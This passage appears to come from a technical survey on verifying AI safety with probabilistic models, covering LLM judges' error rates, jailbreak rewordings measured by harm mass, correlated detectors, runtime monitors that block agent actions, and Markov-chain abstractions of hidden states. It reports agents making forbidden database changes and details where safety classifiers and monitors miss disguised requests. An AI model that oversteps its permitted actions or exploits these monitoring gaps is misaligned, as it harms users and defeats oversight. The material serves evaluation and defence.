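Im and a colleague then labeled 120 episodes by hand. They confirmed 11 forbidden database changes and found 55 episodes correct in every respect. The table shows how each evaluator handled these episodes when the judges could read the full transcript.

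| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy document | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with the policy document | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy document | 0 | 40 |
| Rule comparing expected and actual changes | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

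The rule's score in the middle column is perfect by definition, because Im counted an episode as a forbidden change only if the change was unexpected, which is what the rule tests. Someone must also specify for each task whether a change should happen, and the rule does not check the change's content. The annotators found 53 episodes in which the agent handled the decision to change data wrongly, and the rule flagged only 24 of them. Most of the episodes it missed involved a change that was due but had the wrong content or timing.

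Harm that the judges miss would badly distort a learned chain. Without added safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 episodes, or 11.1%. Suppose an engineer built a chain from those traces and used GPT-4.1 mini to label harm. If the model caught at most one forbidden change in eleven, as in the hand-labeled sample, the chain would put the probability of a forbidden change at about 1% or less.

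People also disagree about some labels. Im and the other annotator read the same policy document and settled on a common criterion, but their judgments of whether the agent had complied still matched in only 74% of episodes. No automatic evaluator did better on this question than a rule that labels every episode "compliant".

### When false alarms outnumber harmful replies

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply with probability 0.4%, and the requirement is at most 1%. A judge flags 95% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The probability of a flagged reply is then

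0.95 × 0.004 + 0.01 × 0.996 = 0.0038 + 0.0100 = 0.0138

The model meets the requirement, but the verification reports a violation. Nearly three quarters of the probability flagged as harmful comes from harmless replies. These are so much more common than harmful replies that even a small error rate among them adds more to the flagged total than the truly harmful replies do.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that medical researchers use for imperfect screening tests. If s is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, f the share of harmless replies it flags and p the measured rate, then the true rate is

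θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Here this gives (0.0138 − 0.01) / 0.94 = 0.004, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on the estimate of f, which comes from human-labeled examples. With 1,000 harmless examples, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of about 0.66 percentage points on θ, which is larger than the harm rate itself. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 43,000 examples. A pruned tree removes the sampling error in p but not the error from estimating f. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly combines a few human labels with many judge labels to test whether a model's rate of unsafe replies exceeds a threshold.

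A false-positive rate of 1% is also optimistic. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judges on harmless conversations with AI companions and found false-positive rates from 3% to 90%, with half of the judges at 26% or higher. Emotional conversations may be unusually hard to judge, but measuring a judge on easier material doesn't solve the problem, because error rates change with the material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published harm judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from adversarial tests. Another judge had flagged all of these replies, but people found only 22% of them harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges' accuracy was on average only slightly above chance. Ordinary replies should be easier, because every reply in this set was either truly harmful or had already misled one judge. Lee and colleagues' correction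 still works if harm is rarer in the tree than in the labeled examples, but not if the judge's error rates differ between the two.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also change its labels. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same replies under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the version, it labeled 13.3% to 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful and 3.2% to 5.2% of GPT-4.1's. Zhang had no human labels to check which version was most accurate.

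In a tree, a single wrong label can matter more than the judge's average error rate. If one refusal has a probability of 0.3 and the judge mislabels it as harmful, the probability of harm computed from the tree rises by 0.3. A person can guard against this with little effort by reading the few most likely replies and correcting their labels.

### Bounded continuation analysis

Kapoor and colleagues used a harm label judged by Qwen2.5-7B in their October 2026 study of models that refuse harmful requests. Their method, bounded continuation analysis, builds a pruned tree with α = 0.99, at most k = 2 tokens at each step and a length of 8 tokens, so the tree has at most 2⁸ = 256 complete branches. The tree's value for harm is called the bounded harm mass.

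They tested four small open models from 2024 on the 100 harmful requests in the public benchmark JailbreakBench. None of the greedy replies was harmful. Each request also has 18 fixed rewordings designed to get past refusals. The table gives the highest harm mass over these rewordings and a correlation with sampled replies.

| Model | Harmful greedy replies | Harm mass, original requests | Highest harm mass over 18 rewordings | Rank correlation with sampled harm |
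|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.53 |

The four models look the same under the greedy test on the original requests, but their harm mass differs by a factor of 100. For Mistral-7B, over a fifth of the probability goes to openings that the judge labels harmful.

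The cap of two tokens makes the low values harder to interpret. With α = 0.99, the tree would keep at least 92% of the probability over eight steps if the cap never applied. If the two most likely tokens had a combined probability of 0.9 at every step, it would keep 43%. The study does not report the diverted probability, so there is no upper bound on harm, and Llama's 0.002 does not prove that it is safer than Mistral.

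Eight tokens is also only about six words, which is enough for "Sure, here is how to do it" but rarely for anything harmful in itself. The judge is therefore mostly predicting how the reply will continue, and it can be wrong because a reply may open with agreement and then refuse, or open with an apology and then help. The harm mass is a lower bound on the probability of openings that the judge flags, which is not the same as the probability of harmful replies. Kapoor and colleagues cite earlier research showing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. This makes openings informative, but it also means that harm could begin just after the eighth token.

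To test whether the harm mass predicts real behaviour, they used all 18 rewordings of 30 of the requests, 540 prompts in total, and sampled 100 replies to each prompt from every model. A different judge, a classifier built for harmful text, labeled these replies. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings of the prompts, where 1 means that the rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated.

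Correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 support using the harm mass to decide where to test. When Kapoor and colleagues chose the rewording with the highest harm mass for each request, they got harmful replies 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as with a random choice. The 540 prompts share requests and rewordings, so they are not independent, but the association remained positive in a regression that accounted for both. Using a second judge also makes it less likely that the correlation only reflects one judge's tendencies.

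However, the correlations don't show that a harm mass of 0.004 means a 0.4% chance of harm. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the prompts, so it would be the same if every harm mass were ten times too small. The squared correlations show that one ranking accounts for between 28% and 54% of the variation in the other. The order is also unreliable among the most dangerous prompts. In a separate experiment, an automated search produced several candidate prompts per run. With Llama, at least one candidate drew a harmful reply in 58% of runs, but the candidate with the highest harm mass did so in only 24%.

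### Averages and maxima over prompts

Rewording the requests raised Qwen2.5-7B's harm mass from 0.004 to as much as 0.907, so a low value for one phrasing is weak evidence of a low value for another. Gross and colleagues also found that innocuous substitutions, such as "athlete" or "contestant" for "player", considerably changed the probability of male-leaning text.

To reach a verdict on more than one prompt, a developer can use the average or the maximum harm probability. The average over a sample of real prompts estimates how often users will encounter harm. The maximum is more relevant when a user searches for the worst prompt. Suppose 999 of 1,000 prompts have a harm probability of 0.0001 and one has 0.9. The average is 0.001, well within a limit of 1%, while the maximum is 90 times that limit. The choice can also reverse a comparison between models. Mistral-7B has the highest harm mass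 on the original requests, but both Qwen models exceed it when the comparison uses the worst of the 18 rewordings.

An average over sampled prompts estimates the average over new prompts from the same source, and certified bounds over distributions of conversations rely on this. The maximum over tested prompts is only a lower bound on the maximum over all prompts, and it can only rise as testers try more.

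Taking a maximum also accumulates the judge's false alarms. Kapoor and colleagues report that, for three of the four models, every request drew at least one reply labeled harmful under some rewording. With 18 rewordings and 100 replies to each, a request meets that standard if the judge flags one reply in 1,800. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about two of 1,800 harmless replies, so a score of 100% on this measure is weak evidence of danger. Llama scored 77%, which suggests that this judge made very few false alarms on Llama's refusals.

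### Detectors that fail together

A developer who doesn't trust one detector may add another. Suppose each misses 5% of leaks of personal data. If their misses are independent, both miss the same leak 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If they miss exactly the same leaks, for example phone numbers written out in words, 5% of leaks still get past both, and the second detector is useless. If they never miss the same leak, no leak gets past both. A developer who knows only the two error rates can therefore conclude only that the joint miss rate is between 0 and 5%.

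The general rule is known as the Fréchet bounds. For two events with probabilities a and b:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, a + b)

LLM judges do tend to fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another to nine models from seven families. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts k judges with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

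k / (1 + (k − 1)·r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much evidence as 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges that compared pairs of replies provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Neither result comes from labeling leaks, but a correlation of 0.39 would make the two detectors above jointly miss 2.1% of leaks, over eight times the figure for independent detectors.

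Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, build label errors into the Markov chain itself. They model a car that approaches a sidewalk and must stop if there is a pedestrian. At every step, the chain draws a label using probabilities from the classifier's confusion matrix, a table showing how often the classifier assigns each label to each kind of object. The car's controller acts on that label, so the model checker's result already includes the effect of wrong labels. However, the chain draws each label independently of the last. A real classifier that overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothing will probably do so again a moment later, and the chain then overestimates the chance that a later look corrects the mistake.

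### Bounds that hold under any correlation

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, June 2026) describes a runtime monitor that does not rely on the independence assumption. Before each of an agent's actions, the monitor computes an upper bound on the probability of a policy violation and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

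In their example, an agent removes personal data from file A, merges the result with file B and is about to email it to an outsider. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

| Step | If independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted copy of A is still sensitive | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.10 |
| Merged file is sensitive | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.300 |

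In the worst case, the tool fails only when file A is sensitive, and the two sources of sensitive data never coincide, so their probabilities add up. A company that blocks emails with a leak probability of 30% or more would stop this one only if it used the worst-case figure. The gap can be much larger if the agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file. The tool will probably miss the same data both times, which leaves the failure probability at 0.1, while assuming independence gives 0.1² = 0.01.

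For longer runs, the monitor records which facts depend on which others, then uses optimisation to look for the worst case. The exact version assigns an unknown probability to every combination of true and false facts and maximises the total probability of the combinations that include a leak, subject to the known probabilities and the rules linking the facts. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n facts, or 64 in the example, so as n grows this quickly becomes too slow for a program that must answer before each action.

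The faster version keeps only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. It arranges them in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, as it is for any real distribution. Some matrices that pass this test don't correspond to a real distribution, so the program searches a larger set than it needs to. The maximum it finds can be too high but never too low, so the bound remains sound. If an engineer knows that certain errors are correlated or independent, the program can use this to tighten the bound.

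The input probabilities also need bounds. Solko-Breslin and colleagues derive them by testing each tool on labeled data and taking an upper confidence limit on its failure probability. For a tool with no failures in 100 trials, that limit is about 3% at 95% confidence.

In tests on 197 runs of shell commands from the InterCode benchmark and 377 agent runs from ATBench, with blocking thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%, the monitor blocked every action that the exact worst-case calculation would have blocked. Unnecessary blocks occurred only on ATBench at the 80% threshold, where they made up 1.7% of all blocks. The average computing time was 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline, an earlier tool that also gives sound bounds.

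A baseline that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the InterCode actions it should have blocked, but much of this shortfall arose because it drew each input probability at random from its permitted range, while the worst case uses the top of the range. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues gave the baseline the top values, it caught 96%, 83% and 94% at the three thresholds. Assuming independence can also block actions unnecessarily. When they specified that sensitive files tend to occur together, only 61% of the baseline's blocks at the 20% threshold were justified, compared with 98% for the new method.

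These scores measure how closely the fast calculation matches the exact one. The detector probabilities in both benchmarks were random numbers and the reference was the computed worst case, so the scores do not show how many real leaks the monitor would stop. The comparison also left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules combined, because the exact calculation was too slow for them. The bounds assume that an attacker cannot make the detectors fail more often than they did in testing.

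On long runs, the worst-case bound can become too loose to use. If an agent merges 50 files that are each sensitive with probability 2%, the bound reaches 100%, while assuming independence would give 64%. The monitor would then block every attempt to send the merged file, or ask a person to approve each one. A tighter bound requires evidence about which errors occur together. A developer can collect it by running all the detectors on the same human-labeled examples and counting their joint failures.

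## Building small chains from hidden states and agent traces

A learned chain does not have the pruned tree's limits on prompts and length, but its transition probabilities are all estimates. Engineers build one in six steps.

1. Record runs of the system. A step is usually one token for a chat model and one action for an agent.
2. Describe each step, either by a vector of numbers from inside the network or by predicates, which are yes-or-no questions such as "are confidential records open?"
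3. Group similar steps into abstract states.
4. Count how often each state follows each other state, and turn the counts into probabilities.
5. Smooth the counts, if moves that never occurred in the recordings should still have some probability.
6. Attach labels such as "harmful" to the states.

The vector in step 2 is usually a hidden state, the numbers a network computes internally for each token, so this version works only for models whose internals the engineer can read. A clustering program then groups nearby vectors. With predicates, two steps belong to the same state if they match on every predicate, so ten predicates give at most 1,024 states. Domain experts choose the predicates in ProbGuard, the household-agent method, whereas *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to guide the abstraction.

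*A Trace-Based, Memory-Constrained Theory of Agentic AI* (Koohestani et al., 2025) describes the grouping formally. An agent and its environment together determine the probability of every trace. An abstraction function assigns each situation to an abstract state, so the trace probabilities also determine the probabilities of sequences of abstract states. Any grouping produces such sequences, but they form a Markov chain only under further conditions, such as lumpability.

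### From counts to probabilities

In the four-state example of the customer-records agent, having records open led directly to a leak 4% of the time, and the probability of ever reaching harm was 1.25%. Suppose an engineer who doesn't know these figures logs 32 runs and counts the following moves.

| From | to working | to exposed | to harm | to done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
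| exposed | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives probabilities of 0.8 for "exposed" to "working", 0.2 for "exposed" to "done" and 0 for "exposed" to "harm". The learned chain has no path to harm, so the model checker reports that the agent meets any limit on the probability of harm. But an agent that leaks on 4% of its visits to "exposed" has about a two in three chance of making ten visits without a leak.

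Laplace smoothing adds a constant a to every count before dividing. With n_ij moves from state i to state j, n_i moves out of state i in total and N states, the estimate is

p(i → j) = (n_ij + a) / (n_i + a·N)

With a = 1, the unobserved move from "exposed" to "harm" gets probability 1/14, or about 7%. The direct move from "working" to "harm" gets 1/104, although this agent cannot leak records before opening them. The engineer leaves the two final states alone, since smoothing would otherwise let a finished run restart. Solving the reachability equations for several versions of the chain gives these results:

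| Version | exposed → harm | working → harm | Probability of ever reaching harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| a = 1 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| a = 1, impossible moves left out | 0.077 | 0 | 0.025 |
| True chain | 0.040 | 0 | 0.0125 |

Whether the chain meets a requirement of "at most 1%" depends on the value of a, which was set by the engineer rather than the recordings. With ten times as many runs in the same proportions, a = 1 would give 0.6%, so the choice of a matters less as data accumulate. It matters more as the number of states grows. Suppose a chain has 32 states and the recordings contain ten moves out of one state, to three different states. With a = 1, the 29 states that never followed it would receive 29/42, or 69%, of its outgoing probability.

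ProbGuard uses Laplace smoothing. The other chains described below use plain counts, so a move that never occurred in the recordings has probability zero in the chain.

### Automata from recurrent networks

This approach is older than today's language models. Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single state vector after each. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to summarise these networks as automata, machines that move between a finite number of states as they read. To get those states, early methods divided the range of each number in the vector into equal intervals or clustered the vectors.

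Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, criticise these methods for fixing the partition in advance, with no way to detect that it is too coarse. Their program starts with all vectors in one group. It compares two automata, one from a learning algorithm that queries the network and one from the current grouping. When the two classify a string differently, the program runs the network on it, then either corrects the first automaton or splits a group. This process exposed strings that some networks misclassified despite perfect accuracy on their training and test data. But the two automata can match each other and still differ from the network, so even a completed extraction does not prove equivalence.

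These automata accept or reject strings and contain no probabilities. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) added probabilities by counting transitions. It first shortened the state vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the coordinates along the few directions in which the vectors vary most. It then divided the remaining space into a grid and treated each cell as a state. By comparing the states and transitions that different inputs visit, it could detect adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to cause errors. It detected 97% of those given to image classifiers and 89% of those given to speech recognisers.

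### LUNA

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to large language models. For each token, Llama-7b computes a vector of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, or 131,072 numbers in total. LUNA shortens these vectors with PCA and divides the resulting space in one of two ways. The grid version keeps 3, 5 or 10 dimensions and cuts each into 5, 10 or 15 intervals. The clustering version keeps 512 to 2,048 dimensions and sorts the vectors into 200 to 600 groups.

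A grid with three dimensions and five intervals per dimension has 125 cells. With ten dimensions and fifteen intervals per dimension, it has about 577 billion, nearly all empty. Song and colleagues also tried hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state determines the probabilities of the observations. They tested 180 settings on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and for every task, the five best settings used an ordinary Markov chain.

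To detect false answers, LUNA then assigns each state the average truthfulness of the training answers that passed through it, and scores a new answer by averaging the values of the states the answer visits. In one example, the model wrongly answered that water vapor is denser than air, and at the word "denser" it reached a state with a truthfulness of 0.01. To detect unusual inputs, LUNA averages transition probabilities instead, on the assumption that unusual text takes rare transitions.

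Song and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two harmful texts have safety scores of 4.8 and 5.6 and two harmless ones have 5.3 and 6.5, where a lower score is more suspicious. The harmful text has the lower score in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

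| What the chain should detect | Model | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in an unusual style | Alpaca-7b | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| same | Llama2-7b | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial inputs | Alpaca-7b | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| same | Llama2-7b | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers to questions | Alpaca-7b | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| same | Llama2-7b | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Incorrect programs (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 0.69 | 0.90 |
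| Incorrect programs (MBPP) | CodeLlama-13b | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Even these modest means overstate performance, because they include only the settings in which normal and abnormal cases differed significantly, which were 20% to 64% of the settings, depending on the task. The last column reports the best setting, chosen after the results were known, so an engineer who must choose one in advance should expect worse results.

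More states helped only up to a point. The AUROC peaked at around 1,000 states with clustering and then declined. With a grid, it eventually fell to 0.5, presumably because new texts then land mostly in cells that contain no training data.

Song and colleagues computed twelve quality measures to help engineers choose a setting. Six describe the chain, including how far it compresses the hidden states, how many states in test data are new, and how often a tiny change to a hidden state moves it into another abstract state. The other six describe the numbers attached to the states. Preciseness, which measures how well a state's average matches the individual cases in it, was the best guide. Its correlation with AUROC across settings was between 0.81 and 1.00. None of the twelve measures tests whether the next state depends only on the present one.

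### ReGA

In *ReGA* (July 2026), Wei, Wu and Sun attribute LUNA's large state counts to its use of all the information in the hidden states. They try to keep only the information that concerns safety, and use only 32 states.

They begin with 256 harmless requests from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, and 64 harmful ones from AdvBench. Each request appears once alone and once with a reply, for a total of 640 texts. The program records the hidden states of the model's middle layer as it reads each text. PCA reduces each vector from about 4,000 numbers to eight, and k-means clustering then sorts the vectors into 32 groups by assigning each one to the nearest of 32 centres. The program can assign a state after every token, so each text becomes a path through the chain.

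PCA finds the directions of greatest variation without using the labels "harmless" and "harmful", so it may also pick up any differences in topic and style between the two datasets.

Each state gets a safety score, the share of training texts in that group that are harmless. Four fifths of the training texts are harmless, so a state unrelated to safety would score about 0.8. Wei and colleagues count transitions only in harmless texts, so a rare transition suggests that a text may be harmful. A text's total score is the sum of the safety scores of its last few states and the probabilities of the transitions between them.

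In one example from the ReGA paper, a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities ends with five states that score 0.92, 0.92, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.12, and the transitions between them have probabilities of 0.88, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.00. The state scores add up to 3.00 and the transition probabilities to 1.77. Their total, about 4.8, is below the threshold of 5.34, so ReGA flags the request. A question about how to sing without drawing attention also produces rare transitions, but its states score 0.80 or more, which keeps the total above the threshold.

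ReGA reached an average AUROC of 0.975 for requests alone and 0.985 for requests with replies across six models with about 7 billion parameters each. The test texts were new but came from the same two datasets as the training texts. Results on other material were weaker. This table lists averages over the six models, using the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the training texts.

| Test material | Share classified correctly |
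|---|---|
| Ordinary texts from other datasets | 97% |
| Harmful texts from other datasets | 87% |
| Harmful requests in technical terms | 40% |
| Harmful requests with misspellings | 40% |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 48% |
| WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborate disguises | 14% |

Wei and colleagues describe ReGA's protection against disguised requests as useful, but on average it missed about two thirds of them. Its main advantage is speed, at about 0.01 seconds per prompt compared with 2.86 seconds when the language model itself judges the prompt. ReGA also caught 81% of the undisguised requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, compared with 21% for a chain in LUNA's style.

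### Chains that classify and chains that prove

LUNA and ReGA both use a Markov chain as a classifier that takes one text and returns a score, and neither checks a temporal formula. A verification result concerns a probability over all runs, such as the chance that a reply ever becomes harmful. A chain that classifies texts well can be useless for verification.

An engineer could export ReGA's 32 states to a model checker and compute the probability of reaching the state with a safety score of 0.12, but the result would be misleading. The transition probabilities come only from harmless texts, so the result would estimate how often harmless texts pass through that state. The model also read these texts, including the replies, from published datasets instead of generating them, so the transitions describe how the texts proceed rather than what the model tends to generate. Wei and colleagues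 also leave out the probabilities of starting in each state, which a classifier doesn't need.

The labels are also a problem, because a PCTL formula needs labels that are true or false, whereas LUNA and ReGA attach averages to states. An engineer could label every state with an average truthfulness below 0.2 "false", but a correct answer might pass through such a state. The formula "eventually false" would then count that answer as an error.

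A high AUROC is no evidence that the transition probabilities are right. With only its safety scores for individual states, ReGA reaches an AUROC of 0.920 on requests, and adding the transitions raises it to 0.975. To help, the transition probabilities only need to be lower for harmful texts than for harmless ones. That is enough for a classifier, because anyone can measure its errors on new labeled texts, but a bound on the probability of harm depends on the actual values of the transition probabilities.

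### TriCEGAR

ProbGuard checks formulas, but it depends on hand-written predicates. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) aims to derive the predicates from the traces. Every time an agent calls a tool, the program records the values of variables the developer has selected, such as the number of steps so far or whether the tests have passed. It then builds a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about these variables, and treats each end point of the tree as an abstract state.

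The program chooses the questions whose answers best predict the agent's next tool. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit when two tools are equally likely and 0 when the next tool is certain. The information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it. Suppose that in ten snapshots the agent next runs the tests five times and commits its code five times, so the entropy is 1 bit. The question "have the tests passed?" splits the snapshots into two groups of five, one with four test runs and one commit, and the other with one test run and four commits. Each group has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. A question that leaves both groups evenly mixed has a gain of zero.

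Predicting the next tool is convenient because every log records it, but it can merge situations that differ in risk. An agent may commit its code the same way after changing a comment as after changing the payment system, though the second commit is much more likely to cause a failure. Koohestani and colleagues classify their method as one that preserves transition probabilities, but their rule for choosing questions doesn't ensure this. The properties that a small state preserves depend on the purpose for which it was built. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) searches for short summaries of an agent's history that keep its success rate intact. These summaries cut the text that the agent reads by up to 71% with no detectable loss of success, but they are not designed to preserve transition probabilities.

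TriCEGAR builds a Markov decision process from the abstract states. The process leaves the choice of tool open and gives each tool's outcomes probabilities estimated from counts. Storm then computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. Koohestani and colleagues suggest that these numbers can serve as conservative indicators of risk, but both assume the most favorable choices. For example, if committing code fails 2% of the time after testing and 40% of the time without it, the lowest probability of failure is 2%, but an agent that skips the tests half the time fails in 21% of cases. A conservative estimate would use the highest probability of failure, here 40%. The lowest is still useful for raising an alarm, because a high value means that no choice of tools would avoid the risk.

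The name refers to counterexample-guided refinement, which Spieker and colleagues also adapted for their trees. Suppose the state "ready to commit" covers both agents that have passed the tests and agents that have skipped them, and only those that skipped them failed in the recorded runs. The merged model still contains a path from passing the tests to failure. The program would search the traces for this path, find no match and split the state with the question "have the tests passed?"

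This test for a false path uses only the log. If a commit can fail after successful tests but never did in the recorded runs, the program would wrongly classify a real danger as a product of the merging. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that the method guarantees nothing about behaviour outside the traces.

So far the refinement exists only as a design. The working prototype builds the tree, estimates the probabilities, runs Storm and flags runs that are improbable under the model. Koohestani and colleagues tested it on a simple agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 traces of randomized operations and 1,000 altered ones. The prototype detected traces with unusual lengths or unusual ratios of reads to writes, but the ratio checks also produced many false alarms. They suspect that some abstract states cover too many different situations, a problem that refinement should fix.

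## When merging states preserves a property

An abstract state covers too many situations if their futures differ. How much this matters depends on the formula and the error an engineer can accept. A merged chain can preserve a property exactly, so that its probability is the same in the chain and in the real system. It can preserve it in one direction, so that a property that holds in the chain also holds in the system, but one that fails in the chain may still hold in the system. It can also preserve it approximately, with a known limit on the error.

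### Lumpability and bisimulation

*Probabilistic Bisimulation* (Katoen, 2011) illustrates exact merging with the dice game craps. A player rolls two dice. A total of 7 or 11 wins at once, and 2, 3 or 12 loses. Any other total becomes the "point", and the player keeps rolling until the point comes up again, which wins, or a 7 comes up, which loses. A direct Markov chain model of the game has nine states: the start, six points, "won" and "lost". With a point of 4, each roll wins with probability 3/36 and loses with probability 6/36. A point of 10 has the same probabilities, so 4 and 10 can share a state. So can 5 and 9, and 6 and 8, which leaves six states. Merging 4 with 6 would be a mistake, because with a point of 6 each roll wins with probability 5/36.

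The mathematicians Kemeny and Snell stated the general rule in the early 1960s. As *Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025) recounts, they called a chain lumpable if its states fall into groups such that the sequence of groups is itself a Markov chain, and they proved a necessary and sufficient condition for this. For any groups A and B, and any two states s and t in A:

Σ_{u in B} P(s, u) = Σ_{u in B} P(t, u)

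States in the same group must have the same total probability of moving to any given group. How that probability is divided among the destination group's members doesn't matter.

Lumpability does not depend on labels, and Larsen and Skou added them in 1989. A probabilistic bisimulation is a grouping of states that meets the condition above and where all states in a group have the same labels. Two states are bisimilar if some such grouping puts them in the same group.

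Bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. For P≤0.01 [ F harm ], this can be shown by induction on n, the number of steps allowed for reaching harm. For n = 0, the probability of reaching harm is 1 in harmful states and 0 in all others, so it is equal throughout each group. Suppose it is equal throughout each group for some n. For a state that is not harmful, the probability for n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step probabilities over the next groups, weighted by the probabilities of moving there. The weights and the n-step probabilities are the same for every member of a group, so the averages are too. As n grows, the n-step probabilities approach the probability of ever reaching harm, which must then also be equal throughout each group. When one formula contains another, the inner one holds in all of a group's states or in none of them, so it can be treated as another label.

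Katoen also gives the converse, that states satisfying the same PCTL formulas are bisimilar. Merging states that are not bisimilar therefore gives a wrong answer for at least one formula, though perhaps not the one an engineer needs. Suppose the customer-records agent opens invoices and medical files equally often, and leaks invoices on 2% of visits and medical files on 6%. A merged "exposed" state with a 4% leak rate still gives the correct probability of harm from the start, 0.0125. But once a medical file is open, the true probability of harm is 0.07, while the merged state gives 0.05. A monitor that uses the merged state to recalculate the risk during a run would therefore underestimate it when a medical file is open.

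Exact merging can save a lot of work in engineered systems. It reduced one version of a wireless protocol that Katoen lists from 3.1 million states to about 136,000. However, an arbitrarily small change to one probability can make two bisimilar states no longer bisimilar, as Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*. A language model's next-token probabilities after similar prefixes such as "The exam was hard" and "The test was hard" will hardly ever match exactly, so exact merging would combine almost no prefixes.

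*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) applies Kemeny and Snell's condition to the reasoning that language models write out. "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" use different tokens but have the same content, so they could share a state. Emadi regards lumpability as a modeling choice because an analyst can keep splitting groups until the condition holds. However, the splitting may end only when every prefix has its own group, which brings back all 10⁹⁴ states. For a chain with 32 states or ten fixed predicates, lumpability is a factual claim about the system and can be false.

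### An agent that retries

Suppose an agent attempts each task until it succeeds. Half of its tasks are easy and half are hard. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 on an easy task and 0.1 on a hard one. The log records only attempts and outcomes, so an engineer builds a Markov chain with a single "attempt" state for both kinds of task.

An easy task takes 1/0.9 = 1.11 attempts on average and a hard one takes 1/0.1 = 10. The log therefore contains 11.11 attempts for every two successes, and the fitted success probability is 2/11.11 = 0.18. Under the fitted chain, the probability that the first n attempts all fail is 0.82ⁿ, but the true probability is 0.5 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ.

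| Failures in a row | Chain with one attempt state | Chain with three attempt states | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| 50 | 0.00005 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 |

The chain with one attempt state overestimates the probability of short runs of failures and underestimates the probability of runs of eight or more. For fifty failures, its estimate is too low by a factor of about 50. If fifty failed attempts lock a customer's account, and this may happen in at most 0.1% of tasks, the chain meets the requirement even though the agent violates it. Checking the average run length wouldn't reveal the error, because the chain's average of 1/0.18 and the agent's average of (1.11 + 10)/2 are both 5.56 attempts.

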